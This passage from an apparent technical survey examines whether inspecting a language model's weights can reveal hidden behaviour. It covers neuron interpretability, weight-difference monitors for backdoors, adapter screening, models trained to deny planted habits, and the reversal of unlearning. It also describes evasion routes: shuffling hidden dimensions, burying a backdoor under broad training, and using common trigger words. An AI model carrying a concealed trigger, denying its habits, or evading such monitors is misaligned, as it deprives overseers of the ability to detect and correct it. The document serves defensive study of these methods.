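In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

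This means that someone explaining a typical prediction can ignore most of the neurons in the chosen experts. A developer couldn't necessarily delete the other 92%, because the 320 neurons are different for every token. A typical prediction may also be a poor guide to a dangerous one. If some rare behaviour depended on weak activations, zeroing them could break it without visibly changing the average error.

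Tigges and colleagues then studied each neuron's function by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into modes. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

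They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used it to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix.
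- A model used it to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. The description "Colorado" would pick out the right passage from random text most of the time, even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts. The second test is more convincing because it checks that the description captures something the model uses. Both tests involve strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

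The choice of text also matters, as the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People want to interpret models to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so an explanation should hold up on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing explanations on jailbreaks, gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and the odd tokens known to make models malfunction. It also proposes that people should learn more about what the model will do from the explanation than from reading the prompt.

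### Judging a neuron by its output

A neuron can activate for seemingly unrelated things and still do something simple. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel, which are related only by name. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

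This neuron would probably still be polysemantic under Barez and colleagues' definition, because it responds to two unrelated things and affects the model's answer on both. Shone and Dunlap instead ask whether a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They found that neurons did so in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This figure is a share of sampled cases and concerns only what the neuron adds, so it isn't a stricter version of Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of poles and depends on how one groups the things a pole responds to. The John neuron easily passes the test based on sampled cases but could reasonably fail Cammarata's.

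Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in one set of numbers changes another set. The lens averages many of these matrices to estimate which words a vector in the middle of the model makes more likely in its output. The average can be unreliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values, and they describe an improved lens that mostly discards the clusters of activations that give poor readings. If the lens misses a neuron's second concept, the neuron will presumably seem simpler than it is.

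This approach suits weight inspection better than studying what activates a neuron does, because the output vector w is a column of a stored matrix and is the same for every prompt. Making the lens requires running the model on a lot of text, but afterwards an inspector could apply it to every neuron without running the model again. The sign is still a problem, as with singular vectors. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w, and an inspector can't be sure of that from w alone.

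Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An inspector could therefore compare neurons from different layers without first working out how to translate between them.

Their third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So the fact is spread across many neurons, and people can still interpret them individually. This may help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact at nearly every layer they tried. If a model recalls a fact through several paths, an edit can interfere with it in several places.

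### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Some behaviours use only a few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". The difficult examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the secretaries near the cars have".

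They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the plural and singular versions by a gradient, much as B-TAP multiplies a weight by a gradient. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations. If m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one, the faithfulness of a circuit is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with every neuron averaged) / (m in the full model − m with every neuron averaged)

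Suppose the full model scores "are" 5 points above the alternative. The gap is 4.8 points with the circuit alone and 1 point with every neuron set to its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 95%. A good circuit should also be complete, meaning that setting its neurons to their averages while leaving everything else active should remove the gap.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. About 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 neurons, or one in 2,300, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that many researchers train to untangle superposition, were no smaller.

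Earlier studies made neurons look worse than they are, partly because they measured the output of the MLP's output matrix, where the contributions of all the neurons have already been added together. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of calculating the scores closed the rest of the gap with sparse autoencoders.

The count of 200 leaves out part of the mechanism, because attention kept running throughout. The test was also less strict than VPD's. Setting the other neurons to their averages shows that the circuit works in one fairly neutral setting. An adversary might find a setting in which the circuit fails, as happened with the smallest sets of subcomponents in the bracket example.

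Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

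One neuron in layer 23 is described as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing the strength of this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

This is about as good as localisation gets, and it came from a task with short questions and one-word answers. Even here, the readable explanation covers 23 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

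### More neurons in larger models

The result from Tigges and colleagues came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds more widely by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed many more of them. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which don't have separate experts.

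| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test. Larger models make smaller errors to begin with, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms for them. I doubt this accounts for much of a twentyfold increase.

 

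The figure from Tigges and colleagues also looks less impressive when it includes the whole layer. They did not alter the model's shared expert, which processes every token and has roughly 500 neurons per layer. Counting those neurons as kept raises the share from 8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in some aspect of code, because they rarely receive anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model Tigges and colleagues used may differ, since its router depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai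 has not yet run this check on it.

None of this shows that the neurons are unreadable, since a prediction could use 286,000 neurons that each have a clear meaning. But nobody could read them all, and a summary would have to leave most of them out.

### Where the compression might be

Readable neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that a typical well-trained transformer compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. This applies to models close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

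One reason is that the stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

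The last reason is that VPD found fewer active subcomponents than neurons in the MLPs of its test model. If the MLPs held many more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect the opposite. This is suggestive, but the model was tiny and the decomposition was incomplete.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes interference between features. If Linsefors is right, this interference would affect neurons too, so an inspector could read the neurons and still misread the connections between them.

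### Readable neurons and localised behaviour

Marking and tracking a behaviour depends less on whether each neuron has a meaning than on how many neurons the behaviour uses and what else those neurons do. Suppose that 2,000 neurons each raise the score of the first word of a harmful answer by 0.005. Together they raise it by 10, which multiplies the odds of that word by about 22,000, but removing any 20 of them lowers the odds by only about a tenth. Even with a perfect description of all 2,000 neurons, there would be no small part of the model to mark.

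Circuit tracing could also miss such a behaviour. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues kept only neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score, and each neuron behind this behaviour contributes at most 0.05%.

Real behaviours probably fall between this example and subject-verb agreement. The counts by inneratom-ai cover everything a model does on a token, including grammar, so a single behaviour presumably needs fewer neurons. But a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens and draw on many subjects, which makes it more like the facts that Shone and Dunlap studied than a choice between "is" and "are".

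Readable neurons may not be separable into safe and unsafe ones either. The John neuron helps the model answer questions about the Bible as well as questions about cracking passwords. Removing it would affect both kinds of answer, and finding it intact would not show whether the model helps with hacking. The same problem would apply to a neuron that adds the name of a chemical or the next step in a list of instructions. An answer may be harmful because of how these pieces are combined, and a list of neurons with their meanings doesn't show which combinations the model will use.

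This view is also compatible with the pruning results. Orgad and colleagues removed individual weights, and each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has more than 12,000 of them. Removing a weight could cut a neuron off from a particular signal without changing the neuron's general meaning, so two versions of a model could have the same neuron labels but behave differently on harmful requests.

Labels are more useful when an inspector has a narrower question, such as what fine-tuning changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Much of that help comes from comparing the fine-tuned model with the original.

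## Finding a hidden behaviour in the difference between two versions of a model

An inspector who has both a fine-tuned model and the version it came from can ignore everything they share. This would avoid much of the dispute over singular vectors, parts and neurons, as long as fine-tuning added something simple enough to recognise without understanding the rest of the model. Several methods have found planted behaviours this way, but mostly in models trained to do one narrow thing, and the mathematics of training suggests that these are the easy cases.

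### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Gradient descent changes a weight matrix in small steps. For a single input vector v, each step adds a matrix of the form

−η g vᵀ

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Zhong and Raghunathan consider what happens when training repeats this on the same input. The vector g differs from step to step but v does not, so after T steps the total change is

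ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) vᵀ

However long the training lasts, the weight change is a single component with one input direction and one output direction, which a singular value decomposition finds immediately.

Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, and v changes as earlier layers learn. But if every example of a hidden behaviour contains the same trigger, the input vectors presumably have a lot in common, so the weight changes are concentrated in a few directions. Fine-tuning on a varied dataset spreads the changes over many more directions.

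### An alarm built from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, first subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. It then takes the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, which gives more than a thousand directions for a model with 32 layers. These first steps don't require running the model.

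The alarm does require running it. At every token, the monitor compares the activation vector h with each direction u:

cos(h, u) = h · u / (‖h‖ ‖u‖)

This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest value for each direction. It then flags any conversation in which a token's value falls outside the range, and widens the range to include that value. For example, if values have stayed between −0.10 and 0.15, a value of 0.40 is flagged and becomes the new upper limit. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, but this doesn't matter because the monitor checks both ends of the range. Because the range widens, a second use of the same trigger could go unflagged, so somebody has to act on the first alarm.

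If n conversations come from the same ordinary traffic, the chance that the latest one has the highest or lowest reading for a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. Measured false alarm rates were mostly around 1% or lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to be extreme in several directions at once.

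A false-alarm rate of one per cent is still high if attacks are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 uses the backdoor, the operator gets about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. The rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic, but the monitor also becomes less sensitive because its ranges can only widen.

### How often the alarm catches a backdoor

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Each backdoor came from low-rank adapters, fine-tuning all the weights, or PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table shows how many triggered conversations the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

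| Training and trigger | Average flagged | Lowest and highest | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, five kinds of trigger | 93% | 67% to 100% | 0.3% |
| All weights, one trigger word | 99% | 93% to 100% | 1.0% |
| All weights, two words required together | 56% | 8% to 100% | 1.0% |
| All weights, either of two words | 73% | 20% to 100% | 1.0% |
| PPO, five models | 99.8% | 99% to 100% | 0.7% |

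The two researchers report that the monitor caught every use of the backdoor at first sight in nine of 13 models. If the operator then blocks the answer, the attack fails. The individual results make the method look less dependable than that count does. For the models with all weights fine-tuned, the researchers tested 35 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. The monitor caught every use in nine of these checkpoints and less than half in ten.

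Some of the low figures may not be real failures, because 14 of the checkpoints date from before the backdoors took hold, at about step 250 of training. The average for the 21 later checkpoints was 79%. But in one training run the figure fell from 79% at step 300 to 17% at step 400, then rose to 41% at step 500, although the trigger and the training data stayed the same. An inspector who had only the step-400 checkpoint would have had a poor monitor and could not have known that it was poor.

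The monitor also has trouble with familiar trigger words. One adapter's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so their readings were already inside the normal range. The monitor flagged 27% of prompts with these triggers before the model began to answer, compared with 53% for a new adapter with rarer triggers. By the end of the answer, the rates were 67% and 70%, so common words can't fully explain the missed prompts.

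On the five PPO models, WeightWatch did much better than BEAT, a method that uses only a model's behaviour and caught between 0% and 17% of triggered prompts. WeightWatch also did better than a simple comparison that flagged a prompt when the difference between the two versions' activations was unusually large. That comparison caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, but it also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts with no trigger. Safety training had also changed how the models process harmful prompts, and the size of a difference can't distinguish between causes, though separate directions sometimes can.

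These directions are still a coarse description. Zhong and Raghunathan concede that their method assumes singular vectors are the right units and that it cannot handle superposition. For example, fine-tuning might add two equally strong behaviours that have different inputs but overlapping output directions. Because singular vectors must be perpendicular, the first would lie halfway between the two output directions and the second would point along their difference. A monitor might still raise the alarm for both behaviours, but nobody could label either vector as one of them, which marking would require.

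The same directions can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and read the ones with the most extreme values along these directions. The word "Midjourney", the name of an image generator, appeared in 1.6% of these extreme conversations for OLMo, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Llama. All three models processed the same million conversations, so the difference comes from the models. OLMo's published training data does contain requests for image prompts. But like output testing, this audit misses any backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the conversations.

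### Screening adapters without running them

People who run a site with thousands of adapters need a method that takes less compute. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) try to recognise poisoned adapters from the weight difference, without using any text. Their detector computes five numbers for each of the four attention matrices in a single layer: the largest singular value, that value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, the overall size of the change, and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

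The third and fourth measure how much one piece dominates. If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 0.8 of the total and the entropy is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the largest makes up 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09. The researchers expected backdoors to look more like the first case, since a rule such as "write HACKED after the token cf" is much simpler than an ordinary task.

A first version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, used 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 100 of them poisoned. It reached 97% accuracy with less than 2% false positives. The current version combines the 20 numbers in a simple classifier, trained separately for each of three small models on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. These classifiers made no errors on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model.

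That is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The new adapters had the same two triggers and familiar clean tasks, and differed from the training set only in their random seeds and data samples. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. Although the detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its true false alarm rate could be up to about 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag hundreds of adapters on a site with 10,000.

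It is also unclear what the detector recognises. The best single statistic was the share of the largest singular value in Qwen, kurtosis in Llama and entropy in Gemma. The overall size of the change was the weakest statistic in all three models, scoring 57% to 61% where guessing would score 50%. Yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters in another small Qwen model. That study covered all 196 adapted matrices instead of four, which may explain the disagreement. Each detector may instead have picked up differences between the training recipes for clean and poisoned adapters, because the size of an update depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on what the model learned.

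Even a reliable detector of this kind would only indicate that a model might have a hidden behaviour. It gives no information about what triggers the behaviour or what the model then does.

### Working out what the change does

Some hidden behaviours are habits that a model has learned to deny. AuditBench provides 56 models for practising on such cases. Each was given one of 14 odd habits, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and then trained not to confess it.

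A crude method using singular vectors can get around the denial. For each matrix in the adapter, researchers kept only the strongest singular component of the weight difference. They asked the resulting model 15 general questions about its quirks, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. A guess matched the true quirk in 85% to 98% of cases for models that had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

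The idea was that the habit might occupy the strongest piece and the training to hide it the weaker ones. Many of the differences did have one dominant piece, as measured by the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give (9 + 1 + 1) / 9, or about 1.2, so the matrix behaves almost as if it had a single piece. Most matrices the researchers plotted for one adapter had values between 1 and 2.

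Nobody has confirmed that habit and concealment separate like this. A simpler explanation for the gap between the two kinds of model is that those that hadn't learned from documents were less able to describe their habits in the first place, and discarding the concealment can't change that. Before any training to hide their habits, the models that had learned from documents confessed 59% of the time, and the others 10.5%.

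The technique also did badly on a model with many habits at once. This model exploits 52 known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. With one piece per matrix, none of the investigator's ten guesses was right. With two pieces, three guesses were right. With three pieces, the investigator again got only three right, but began to suspect a connection with reward models.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap instead compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an apparently unrelated subject. They found that fine-tuning tends to reuse the functions neurons already had. If that holds generally, an inspector could label the original's neurons once and use those labels for many fine-tuned versions.

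A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes the blind test behind the claim that neurons help auditors. The test covered 68 adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and ten without. Claude Opus 5.5 was the auditor and examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
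| Outputs, and steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

In one case, the model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. This is the best evidence so far that comparing versions can reveal a backdoor before anyone finds its trigger.

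Neurons account for less of the improvement than a reader might assume from the headline figures. Of the 35 percentage points between the first auditor and the third, 21 came with steering along the largest changes, which needs no neuron labels. The percentages also leave out the ten clean adapters, so they don't measure how often an auditor reports a hidden behaviour where there is none. The same Claude model judged the findings, although it could check them against each adapter's training description.

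Narrow fine-tuning can leave visible traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two versions' activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents limited to simple prompting, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

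### Changes that hide knowledge

Unlearning methods fine-tune a model to forget a subject, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. The difference between the weights before and after can help show whether the model has really forgotten it.

WeightWatch flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books. For two models trained to lose hazardous knowledge or harmful abilities, the figures were 36% and 95%. Zhong and Raghunathan then tried to undo the unlearning. When a token's activation h was extreme along a direction u, they removed that component:

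h′ = h − (h · u)u

where u has length 1. In one model, unlearning had lowered the score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing the components brought it back to 56.2%. To get this far, they had to set the alarm so loosely that it flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations, and with the usual setting the score reached only 39.7%. The Harry Potter model was different. After the same treatment it named the series correctly but credited it to R. L. Stine, so its training seems to have replaced some of the facts and not merely blocked them.

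Shone and Dunlap found hidden knowledge in a larger group of models. According to 新智元, they tested 23 models that had supposedly unlearned the cybersecurity knowledge in a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some scored close to 25%, as they would by guessing among four letters. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. Fourteen models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

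Comparing neurons suggested how the models were suppressing these answers. Four methods blocked the answers near the output by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, one method by hundreds of times and the others by 3 to 50 times. Other methods worked more like a backdoor, with any text about cybersecurity triggering a disruption of the model's internal calculations. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

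This is good evidence that the difference between two versions of a model can reveal a small mechanism for hiding something. But the difference doesn't contain the dangerous knowledge itself, because that knowledge was in the model both before and after unlearning, so subtraction cancels it.

### The need for a trusted earlier version

The same cancellation limits every method here. Write the original weights as C + D, where D is a hidden behaviour and C is everything else. If fine-tuning adds F, then

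ΔW = (C + D + F) − (C + D) = F

and D has vanished. If somebody planted a backdoor before releasing the original model, comparing it with its descendants won't show the backdoor unless later training happens to alter it. The same goes for anything a model picks up in pretraining, which probably includes most of the knowledge behind the harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues studied. An inspector can clear what was added to a model only to the extent that somebody trusts the earlier version.

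Developers have the earlier versions of their own models, so they are well placed to look for what a particular stage of training added. Outsiders often lack a suitable earlier version to compare against. Some companies release only a finished model, and a base model from before all fine-tuning is a poor substitute for the last trusted checkpoint, because the difference then combines the changes from every later stage.

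Even with the original model for comparison, an inspector still has to tell legitimate changes from harmful ones. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the direction behind refusal. All of them differ from their originals, and whoever changed them could also have added a backdoor. The inspector has to explain enough of the difference to be confident that the rest is harmless.

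Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models without comparing two versions of each model. They used a general direction that had helped detect backdoors in earlier research, but it worked no better than random directions. This suggests that a ready-made direction can't replace the ones WeightWatch takes from a particular model's weights, though the researchers did not test WeightWatch itself.

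An attacker can also make the original model useless for comparison by shuffling a model's hidden dimensions. Zhong and Raghunathan mention that this would defeat their method, because subtraction would then compare unrelated weights. An inspector would probably notice the suspiciously large difference, but would have to undo the shuffle before learning anything else.

### What reinforcement learning does to the weights

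Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers over a long period and a wide range of tasks. Unlike a planted backdoor, a bad habit learned this way may have no trigger, and it may come from thousands of different situations in which it happened to earn a reward.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning altered only 5% to 30% of a model's weights and left the others effectively unchanged. Training those weights alone produced nearly the same model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same range for reinforcement learning and reports that supervised fine-tuning changed about 85% to 95% of the weights.

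Inspecting only the changed weights leaves less to examine, but in a model with eight billion weights, 5% to 30% is still between 400 million and 2.4 billion. The changed weights were also spread over nearly all the matrices, and *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that almost all the updates were nearly full-rank, meaning they had almost as many separate directions as the matrices allow.

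In the worst case, all the directions are equally strong, so the top 20 in a matrix with 4,096 would hold 0.5% of the change and WeightWatch would be monitoring an arbitrary sample. Real updates may be less even, because a full-rank matrix can still have a few dominant directions. The studies show that many directions change, but not how much of the change is in the strongest ones.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't stop the method from working. WeightWatch gave its most consistent results on the five PPO models in the table above, which learned their backdoors through reinforcement learning. But each of those backdoors had a fixed trigger and a single effect. Whether the method works seems more likely to depend on the breadth of the training than on the algorithm.

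Training a model on more tasks could hide a behaviour without weakening it. Suppose a backdoor adds one piece of strength 3 to a matrix, and the rest of the fine-tuning adds perpendicular pieces no stronger than 2. The backdoor then ranks first by strength. If longer training on other tasks adds 50 pieces of strength 5, the backdoor drops to 51st. It still works as before, but a method that examines only the top 20 pieces would miss it.

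### Diluting the behaviour to see when the trace disappears

Most experiments so far changed the behaviour and the training method together, so they can't show which made detection easy. A better test would keep one hidden behaviour at the same strength while varying how much else the model learns. OLMo would be a suitable model because its training data and the copies saved during training are public.

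Researchers could train a backdoor into one copy of a model on its own, and into others along with ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much ordinary data. In further copies, they would add it during long reinforcement learning on many tasks, or during pretraining. They would adjust the number of backdoor examples until the trigger worked equally often in every copy. For each copy, they would also train a counterpart in the same way but without the backdoor, then give all the models to inspectors who didn't know which ones had it. One group would examine the weight differences, and another would test outputs using the same amount of computing power.

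The twins would serve as controls for false accusations and help explain failures. If inspectors missed a backdoor when they subtracted the original model, they could subtract the clean twin instead. If they then found the backdoor, that would mean it had left a recognisable trace that the other training had obscured, so better ways of sorting the difference might recover it. If they still missed it, that would be much worse for weight inspection, because no outside inspector will ever have a comparison that close.

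## Language models that read weights, compared with tests that run the model

The methods in the previous section produce directions, statistics or neuron labels, which a person then has to interpret. Since 2025, several groups have tried to automate that step with language models that take in weights, or a summary of them, and describe their effect in words. Some are very accurate on models that resemble their training examples, but in the comparisons so far, tests that run the inspected model have mostly done as well or better.

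### A model that describes its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which gets a fine-tuned model to describe how it differs from the original. If M is the original model, δ the weight difference and A a specially trained adapter, the inspector runs

M + δ + A

and asks what the model learned in fine-tuning. The same A has to work for every δ. The order of addition doesn't matter, so M + A can also count as an interpreter that receives δ as an addition to its own weights.

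Training A requires many weight differences with known effects, so Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of them. For each one, they had a language model write answers in the style of a fan of some topic, such as the NBA. They trained a small adapter to answer in that style only when the prompt began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these adapters to train A and the other 100 to test it, asking for the hidden topic without giving the code.

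A judge model scored each guess from 1 (hardly related to the topic) to 5 (nearly identical). With Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, DIT averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT also scored at least 4.58 with a different kind of trigger, absent from its training set. Someone who knew the trigger could do about as well by putting it in 20 questions, so the benefit of DIT is that the inspector doesn't need to know the trigger.

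A DIT adapter trained on one kind of change did not generalize to another. Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned models on sets of invented news stories, each set based on one headline. An adapter trained to recover the headlines scored 4.22, but the one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25, close to the lowest possible score.

DIT could not find triggers either. When Goel and colleagues trained A to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right in any of five models. They suggest triggers may be inherently harder to find. The model can name the topic just by producing some version of the hidden behaviour, but to name the code it has to work backwards from whatever mechanism recognises the code.

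DIT may not read weights at all. The inspector runs the changed model, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that A may have learned to interpret activations.

Later versions used more varied training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results than any other method on AuditBench, the collection of 56 models that deny their odd habits, though this does not mean such adapters are usually right. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained a basic version on 520 models and found that it quickly memorised them. To get more examples, they averaged the weights of pairs of training models and combined the two descriptions. This raised the share of answers that identified the hidden habit by 4.7 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, the gain was only 0.4 points.

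### Giving the weights to a separate reader

*LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a system that examines a fine-tuned model without running it. Its reader is a version of the original model that receives the difference between the two models' weights as part of its input. The model card *LoRAcle* gives the steps for a reader based on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights.

The developer first fine-tunes many copies of the original model, each for 16 steps on a small set of documents. For each copy, a script extracts the 16 strongest directions of change at seven places in each of 48 layers, which makes 5,376 vectors. The reader's prompt has a reserved position for each of them. After an early layer, the script adds the vector v to the activation h at its position:

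h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The reader then answers a question about the documents, and training adjusts it until its answers are right. In one example from the published *LoRAcles* training data, the correct answer is that the model learned practical advice on managing asthma. The formula gives every vector the same length as the activation at its position, so the reader gets the directions in order of strength but not how strong each one is.

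This approach needs no hand-made behaviours, because any set of documents can supply questions and answers. *LoRAcles* reports that performance rose smoothly as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000, and that the readers did better on AuditBench than any earlier tool. They were also the first to have some success at describing triggers, at least meaningful ones. The triggers that DIT failed to describe were arbitrary codes.

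One such reader is still far from reliable. ceselder's model card, *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, reports that at least one of six attempts identified the habit in 48.2% of the AuditBench models, but only 13.1% of individual attempts were correct. For the 27 models with at least one correct answer, an average of 1.6 of the six answers were correct, and an inspector would still have to find out which ones. According to the card, loose descriptions of the habits inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, so scores from different projects may not be comparable.

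LoRAcles sometimes hallucinate, and they can attach the wrong name to a real event from the training documents. They also describe only the most prominent changes from fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness for finding backdoors, because a backdoor may be one of the less prominent changes in a broad fine-tune.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried the harder task of reading a model without an earlier version to subtract. If this worked on large models, it could reveal a backdoor that was already in the earlier version, which subtraction would cancel out. They turned each row of a small model's weight matrices into one input for a language model with three billion weights, the oracle, and labelled it with the matrix it came from. They trained the oracle on about 4,400 tiny transformers with deliberate, harmless defects, such as dead neurons, but no backdoors.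 To judge a new model, they asked the oracle 13 questions about such defects and combined the answers into a score.

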